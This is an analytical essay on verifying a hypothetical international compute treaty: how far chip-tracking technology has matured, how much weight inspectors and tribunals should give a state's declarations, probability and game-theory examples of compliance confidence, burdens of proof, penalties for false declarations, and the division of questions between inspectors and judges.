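Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research and development. But they thought governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, inspectors could station someone in the data centre if they cannot yet rely on a tamper-proof chip. Scher and colleagues later made chip tracking central to MIRI's draft treaty.

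The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about the technology. It finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including major investment in developing and installing equipment. This conclusion is more persuasive because the analysis deliberately uses pessimistic technical and political assumptions.

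In a November 2026 Safe AI Forum paper, Shih and colleagues put more emphasis on what the United States and China would both accept. They call for research that both countries can trust, and for more testing with public authorities and companies. This is a sensible priority, because China could not rely on a sensor that only American engineers had examined, even if it worked perfectly.

| Assessment | What could work soon | What still needs work |
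|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2024 | Inspections, cameras, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Most technical methods, for years |
| Oxford Martin, 2025 | Some agreements, with existing hardware | Equipment for data centres, for a few years of serious effort |
| Safe AI Forum, 2026 | Depends on the mechanism, since they vary in maturity | Joint research, testing and practical arrangements |

The three assessments are not fully independent, because the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists contributors from both MIRI and the Safe AI Forum. But they are consistent with other evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, were still in research and development in April 2026. The most feasible mechanisms mainly help governments to monitor chips or administer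 rules at home.

If State A's treaty took effect next year, inspectors could count its declared chips, install cameras, interview staff and compare its total with sales records. But they could not yet prove what the chips had computed without seeing a lot of code and data that companies want to keep secret. Oxford Martin's estimate of a few years seems reasonable for declared sites, if governments start paying for the work. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support verification tools, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo has an interest in the subject, since it develops verification hardware and hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment.

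Verification can begin under export controls, before there is a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using these controls to test location checks and other mechanisms that a later agreement could adopt. Such tests would be especially useful for finding undeclared sites, where progress on network taps and power sensors helps very little. If a state agreed to location checks on every new chip, a hidden data centre would be harder to supply, but the state's existing chips would remain outside the system until inspectors found and registered them.

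## Should a declaration bind inspectors and tribunals?

Inspectors cannot yet prove what State A's chips have computed, so they must decide how much weight to give State A's own account. Negotiators can settle this in advance by writing one of four rules into the treaty.

The treaty could make a declaration conclusive, so that inspectors and judges must accept it even if other evidence contradicts it. The US Supreme Court treated the Soviet statement in *Pink* this way. The treaty could instead create a rebuttable presumption, under which they accept the declaration until someone produces contrary evidence of a stated strength. It could require respectful consideration, the standard from *Animal Science*, and let them weigh the declaration alongside everything else. Or it could give the declaration no special weight, so that they test it like any other claim.

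| What State A declares | Conclusive | Presumed true | Respectful consideration | No special weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Its law requires a licence above 10^25 FLOP | Inspectors accept this even if the statute says otherwise | They accept it until a text or ruling contradicts it | They weigh the regulator's account with the texts and rulings | They read the statute for themselves |
| (2) The law is in force and enforced | They may not question the regulator's record | They accept it until, say, a large model turns up without a licence | They give the regulator's report more credit if files support it | They pick models and ask for each licence |
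| (3) It holds 200,000 H100-equivalents at five sites | A count of 170,000 changes nothing | The figure stands until a count or sales records contradict it | The figure is one estimate among several | They count the chips |
| (4) No unlicensed run has taken place | The inquiry ends | Other parties must find evidence of a run | They weigh the denial with computing records | State A must account for its chips' time |

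No single rule suits all four claims. For the first, a presumption in State A's favor works well if State A has applied the same reading to its own companies for years. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach to Congo's reading in *Diallo*. A reading that State A first puts forward in its declaration deserves only respectful consideration. On the second claim, inspectors can presume that the official gazette gives the right start date, but they should give the word "enforced" no special weight without licensing files. The chip count also deserves no special weight. On the last claim, inspectors should determine what the chips did as a question of fact. Whether that use was "unlicensed" depends partly on State A's law, so that word should get the same treatment as the first claim.

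A declaration with no special weight is still useful. The figure of 200,000 gives inspectors a specific claim to disprove, and State A can't easily explain away a mismatch with a number it chose itself.

### How ship certificates work

Shipping law already uses a rebuttable presumption. Under the Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982), the state where a ship is registered must make sure the ship carries certificates of its condition and inspect it periodically to check that they are accurate. Other states must treat these certificates as equal to their own unless there are "clear grounds" for believing that the ship's condition does not substantially match them.

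The convention also gives states stronger powers when they have stronger evidence. If a coastal state has clear grounds to believe that a passing ship broke pollution rules in its economic zone, it may demand information about the ship's identity and route. It may board the ship if the violation caused a substantial discharge and the crew refuses to answer or gives answers that plainly contradict the facts.

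A compute treaty could copy these steps, but the presumption would be harder to rebut. Ships visit foreign ports, where officials can see a corroded hull, but State A's data centres remain in its own territory. Contrary evidence would have to come from satellite images, chip sales or insiders, none of which reveals much about what a chip computed. If inspectors had to presume that no unlicensed run took place, that presumption would in practice be almost impossible to rebut.

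### The case for making declarations conclusive

The argument for making a declaration binding is that a state knows its own law best, that sovereign equality requires other states to trust it, that accepting other states' declarations helps protect its own declarations, and that intrusive checks expose secrets. China's Ministry of Commerce relied on the first two points when it asked American courts to accept its account of China's vitamin C rules.

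State A's officials probably know its law better than any foreigner, sometimes because the law is unpublished. In *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co*, the manufacturers' expert argued that Chinese officials can impose binding requirements orally, even by telephone (Clarke 2018). If that is right, an outsider who reads only the statutes will miss part of the law.

But State A also benefits if inspectors conclude that it complies, and a false account of a rule is especially hard to disprove when the rule is unwritten. In the vitamin C case, the ministry refused to let any of its officials testify, so the buyers' lawyers could not question the people who supposedly gave the orders.

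State A could reply that inspectors have interests too, particularly if they work for a rival government that would like to find a violation. This is a good reason to have a neutral inspectorate and to let State A comment on draft reports, as the UN's 1540 Committee does with its matrices, but it doesn't justify preferring State A's account to the text of its own statute.

Sovereign equality means that no state can judge another without the other's consent. A state consents to inspection when it joins the treaty. The other parties are sovereign too, and if a state's declaration bound inspectors and tribunals, that state alone would decide whether the others had received what they bargained for.

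There is also little evidence that states are insulted by anything less than complete trust. The Chinese ministry warned the US Supreme Court that a less deferential rule would be "profoundly disrespectful" and could cause an international incident. Clarke thinks the ministry exaggerated, because many American courts had applied such a rule for years, apparently without trouble. The ministry's lawyer could not name a country that followed the rule he wanted when Justice Elena Kagan pressed him for one.

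The best reply is that some states consent under pressure. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of air strikes, and a small country might join a compute treaty because it would otherwise lose access to chips. Such a country could fairly complain of unequal treatment under MIRI's draft treaty, which would have American and Chinese inspectors approve large training runs. The treaty could address this by recruiting inspectors from many countries and giving them the same access everywhere, including in the United States and China.

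A government that challenges its rivals' declarations will face challenges to its own, but it can gain from being open to challenge. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an AI pact does not need trust, but that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Inspectors could not provide that confidence if each side had to accept the other's declarations.

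*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also warns that other countries might take extreme preventive action against the United States if they come to see American AI development as a severe threat. The United States could reduce this risk by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise alone would demonstrate very little, since a government with hostile plans could make the same one, so honest states need some form of checking to set themselves apart.

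A country with the world's best laboratories has more secrets to lose in an inspection than one that rents its chips and copies published methods, so it may prefer that no country be inspected at all.

Confidential methods, such as re-running part of a training run on a trusted cluster, could let inspectors check declarations while seeing less of what companies want to keep secret. Until these methods are ready, inspectors will either see more than companies want to show them or accept more uncertainty. The declaring state can reasonably ask for limits on what inspectors see, but its need for secrecy isn't evidence that its declaration is true.

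### How much a declaration should change anyone's mind

Suppose that 90% of states comply with a treaty and all of these declare that they comply. Of the states that violate it, 95% make the same declaration. It is easier to follow the numbers with 1,000 imaginary states, of which 900 comply and 100 do not. All 900 honest states and 95 of the violators declare compliance, so the chance that a state which declares compliance really does comply is

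900 ÷ (900 + 95) ≈ 90.5%.

Before anyone declared anything, it was 90%. The declaration adds only half a percentage point because honest and dishonest states nearly all make it.

Now suppose inspectors have a check that catches 80% of false declarations but also wrongly flags 5% of true ones. Of the 900 honest states, 855 pass. Of the 95 false declarations, 19 pass. The chance that a state which passes really complies is

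855 ÷ (855 + 19) ≈ 97.8%.

| Group | Comply | Violate | Share that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Declare compliance | 900 | 95 | 90.5% |
| Declare compliance and pass the check | 855 | 19 | 97.8% |
| Declare compliance and fail the check | 45 | 76 | 37.2% |

The check is fairly accurate, but more than a third of the states that fail it are honest, because there are so many honest states to flag by mistake. Inspectors should therefore ask more questions after a failed check before anyone announces a violation. If they ran a second check with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 96% of the states that failed both would be violators.

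The check matters more than the declaration, but only if it is good at finding violations. If it caught 30% of false declarations, which might be realistic for hidden data centres, passing it would raise confidence to only about 93%. Confidence also depends on how many states the other parties already believed complied. If they thought only 70% did, the original check would leave them about 92% sure of a state that passed. Nobody has measured the compliance rate for a compute treaty, so two governments could reasonably reach different levels of confidence from the same inspection report.

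Whether a few percentage points matter depends on what a government could lose. Imagine that State B has to choose between restraint and racing ahead with a dangerous AI system. It values the possible outcomes as follows:

| State B's choice | State A complies | State A secretly races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | −15 |
| Racing | 3 | 0 |

If p is the chance that State A complies, restraint is worth 4p − 15(1 − p) to State B on average, and racing is worth 3p. Restraint is better only if p is above 15/16, or about 94%. With State A's declaration alone, p is 90.5%, which is too low to persuade State B to choose restraint. If the declaration has passed the check, p is high enough.

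Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. With the values in the table, this is true once each side is confident enough that the other is complying. But if State B valued racing ahead of a restrained rival at 5 instead of 3, restraint would never be its better choice. Even if inspectors made State B certain that State A was complying, they would reduce only its fear of being cheated, not its temptation to cheat.

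### Could better checks make agreement harder?

Checking has a drawback that the arithmetic leaves out. In *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks article that proposed "filterability", Daley (2026) argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. His example is a treaty under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of compute in advance and let the other side monitor it. The treaty would only give each country warning of what the other was doing, without capping the runs.

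The evidence used to check a declaration could also reveal sensitive information. To confirm the size of a run, monitors might want chip inventories, network traffic and records of how busy the chips were. The same data could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Even a series of brief compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

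A government that fears monitors will spy on it will restrict what they see, which leaves the other side less certain that the government is complying. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then point to the uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Daley expects AI to speed up this cycle, since better analysis helps monitors find both violations and secrets.

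He bases the political step on the history of nuclear test bans. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a very large cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and whether other signs would give the test away. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, then argued that any chance of cheating was unacceptable.

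The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Iraq fits it quite well, because even after years of inspections some governments still treated the remaining gaps as proof of a violation. But more access helped settle the dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests and reduced doubts about South Africa's uranium.

The cycle also affects some of State A's claims much more than others. Inspectors can read a published statute without learning any secrets. A chip count reveals the size of a site, but analysts can already estimate that from satellite images, as they did at Horinger. Daley's argument is strongest for the claim that no unlicensed run took place, because checking it requires the most sensitive records.

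In the probability example, raising the share of false declarations that the check catches from 80% to 95% would raise confidence in a state that passed from 97.8% to 99.4%, and raising it to 99% would bring confidence to 99.9%. A government that insists on certainty will always have a reason to ask for more access, but one that had settled on 97% would have been satisfied with the 80% check. The parties should therefore agree, before the treaty takes effect, on the size of violation that inspectors must be able to find, how likely they must be to find it and how quickly.

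Daley wants independent teams to test possible methods of cheating under assumptions that both sides have accepted, and to publish how uncertain their results are. New demands for access would then have to be based on tested evidence. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing monitoring methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley acknowledges that AI is developing too fast for another twenty-year effort, and that his proposals would slow the cycle but not end it.

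Making declarations conclusive would not end doubts about their accuracy. Inspectors would have to stop questioning them, but intelligence agencies would not, and opponents of the treaty would have even more uncertainty to cite.

### Proof and promises in China and the United States

Some Chinese and American specialists agree that promises are not enough. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, rejects the common advice to build trust first and cooperate later. Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first trusting each other, and Dong thinks scientists from several countries should start building tools for AI verification now, including tests that third parties can repeat and records that reveal tampering.

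Dong also explains why each government doubts the other's assurances. The Chinese government sees a safety evaluation based on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. The American government takes little comfort in a Chinese safety pledge, however sincere, without outside verification. On this view, a certificate from an American institute would persuade China no more than a Chinese declaration would persuade the United States, so the two countries would have to design the tests together.

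Dong does not speak for the Chinese government, which asked for conclusive deference in the vitamin C case. But its commerce ministry was defending Chinese companies in a foreign court, and Beijing might take a different view of a treaty that also let it check American declarations. Shih and colleagues, who include both Chinese and Western researchers, argue that verification could allow more cooperation between the two countries.

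American opinion is divided. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the US government speed up work on verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. Their full report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the official dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, goes further on access by proposing to place an independent evaluator with an employee's access inside each frontier laboratory, according to *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* in The Indian Express.

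Two American think tanks doubt that any of this would work. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to talk to Beijing but sign nothing. It argues that a research programme that obeys an AI treaty looks the same as one that breaks it, so the honest party would restrict itself while the other gained an advantage. The National Institute for Public Policy calls it a category error to apply arms control's method of counting and capping weapons to AI, which is a general-purpose technology. In its view, countries are competing over inputs such as compute, factories, talent and energy.

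These objections are persuasive against a treaty that limits what models can do, but weaker against one that limits compute, because inspectors can count chips, and chips are among the inputs that the National Institute for Public Policy considers decisive. R Street is right that a violation could go unnoticed at a hidden site. But if the United States signed no treaty, it would have no right to inspect Chinese sites, and American intelligence agencies would have to look for hidden data centres without chip registers or declared totals to compare with what they found.

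In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the legal website Just Security on 18 November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Their proposal depends on these checks. State A's declaration would be part of the reporting. An auditor who had to accept it as conclusive would not be independent, so the proposal is incompatible with the strictest rule of weight.

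### Words that someone can test

Drafters can prevent many disputes through their choice of verbs. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticises the White House accord with AI companies, which President Trump described as "morally binding", for declaring that "we believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls. Nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded this way. The article's author, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment, prefers "will" or "shall".

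The treaty should also define its own technical terms. If the meaning of "training run" depends on national law, State A can change its obligations by amending a statute. Dong complains that American terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect certain firms. A definition negotiated by all the parties would be less open to that criticism. The Convention on the Law of the Sea shows how to combine a common standard with national legislation. Each state writes its own rules on pollution from its ships, but these must "at least have the same effect" as the accepted international rules.

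### Texts, decisions and unwritten rules

State A should have to supply the legal texts and decisions behind its declaration, on stricter terms than the Council of Europe's convention on foreign law sets. Under that convention, a state replies "as rapidly as possible" and in its own language. Inspectors would need a fixed deadline and a translation. They should also be able to ask for earlier versions of a law, because a training run may have started before an amendment. The convention's drafters thought courts could ask about rules no longer in force.

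Unwritten rules need a separate clause. If State A says that its regulator ordered a company by telephone to apply for a licence, the state should have to write down the order, name the official who gave it and let inspectors interview the company. Until then, inspectors should treat the rule as unproven. This may be unfair to governments that do regulate by unwritten orders, but accepting such rules on a state's word alone would let any state invent one after someone found a gap in its law.

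### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof should depend on who holds the evidence. State A controls its statutes, licensing files and chip registers, so it should have to produce them. A party that suspects a secret data centre should first have to show clear grounds.

The parties could define "clear grounds" partly in numbers. An unexplained gap of 2,000 H100-equivalents between sales records and declared chips might be enough, because that many chips could reach the licence threshold within months. For a country with 200,000 chips, though, that gap is only 1% and could easily be a bookkeeping error, so at first it should entitle inspectors only to an explanation. If State A refused or gave an answer that the records contradicted, inspectors could visit the site or take a larger sample. If the gap remained, they would report that they could not verify the declaration, as the IAEA can.

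A clause on weight could be quite short:

*Inspectors shall accept a party's account of its own law unless they have clear grounds to doubt it. They shall establish all other facts for themselves. No party's account of this treaty binds another party.*

This means State A's reading of its law is presumed correct even when the reading is new. More cautious parties could limit the presumption to readings that a regulator had published and applied before any dispute arose.

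### Penalties for false declarations

The European convention on foreign law has no rule on false or incomplete replies, because its drafters left liability to each country's own law. A compute treaty should have such a rule, because State A has a stake in what it declares.

Penalties could make declarations more informative. In the example above, 95% of violators falsely declared compliance. Suppose the threat of a penalty reduced that to 50%, with the other half admitting the violation or refusing to declare. The chance that a state declaring compliance had actually complied would then rise from 90.5% to 94.7%, even before any inspection. That would be just enough to persuade State B to choose restraint.

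Harsh penalties for every error would lead officials to hide the mistakes they found. The treaty should let a state correct its declaration without penalty if it does so promptly and before inspectors raise the issue. But repeated corrections, like those Assad's Syria made only after inspectors asked questions, should lead to closer inspection. Full penalties should require proof that the state knew its statement was false, or at least more than one failed check, because many states that fail a single check are honest.

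Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as tougher inspections or the suspension of access to the other side's market. He also points out that a penalty cannot undo the harm if inspectors discover a prohibited run after a company has finished training the model and copied it. State A should therefore have to declare large runs before they start, and inspectors should be able to request a pause while they investigate a serious discrepancy.

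### Which questions go to inspectors and which to judges

Inspectors should settle questions of fact, and a tribunal should settle questions of law. Since inspectors can't start counting without some interpretation of the rules, the treaty should let them adopt one provisionally.

| Question | Who decides first | Who decides if State A objects | Weight of State A's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips are at the five sites? | Inspectors | A second inspection team | None |
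| Does the regulator enforce the licence rule? | Inspectors | The treaty's governing council, using the inspectors' report | None without supporting files |
| Does State A's statute cover fine-tuning? | Inspectors, provisionally | The tribunal | Presumed correct if it matches earlier practice; otherwise respectful consideration |
| Does the treaty cover fine-tuning? | Inspectors, provisionally | The tribunal | None beyond that of any other party |
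| Is State A in breach? | The governing council | The tribunal | None |

The United States and China may refuse to accept a tribunal. The parties could then ask a standing panel of lawyers from several countries for advisory opinions and let the governing council decide, with no state voting on its own case. This would be a weaker safeguard because council members might vote according to their alliances. But a published legal opinion would make it harder for them to pretend that the treaty was unclear.

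Inspections should continue while a legal dispute is pending. If a state could halt them by arguing that the treaty doesn't cover fine-tuning, a company could finish its fine-tuning run before the judges ruled.
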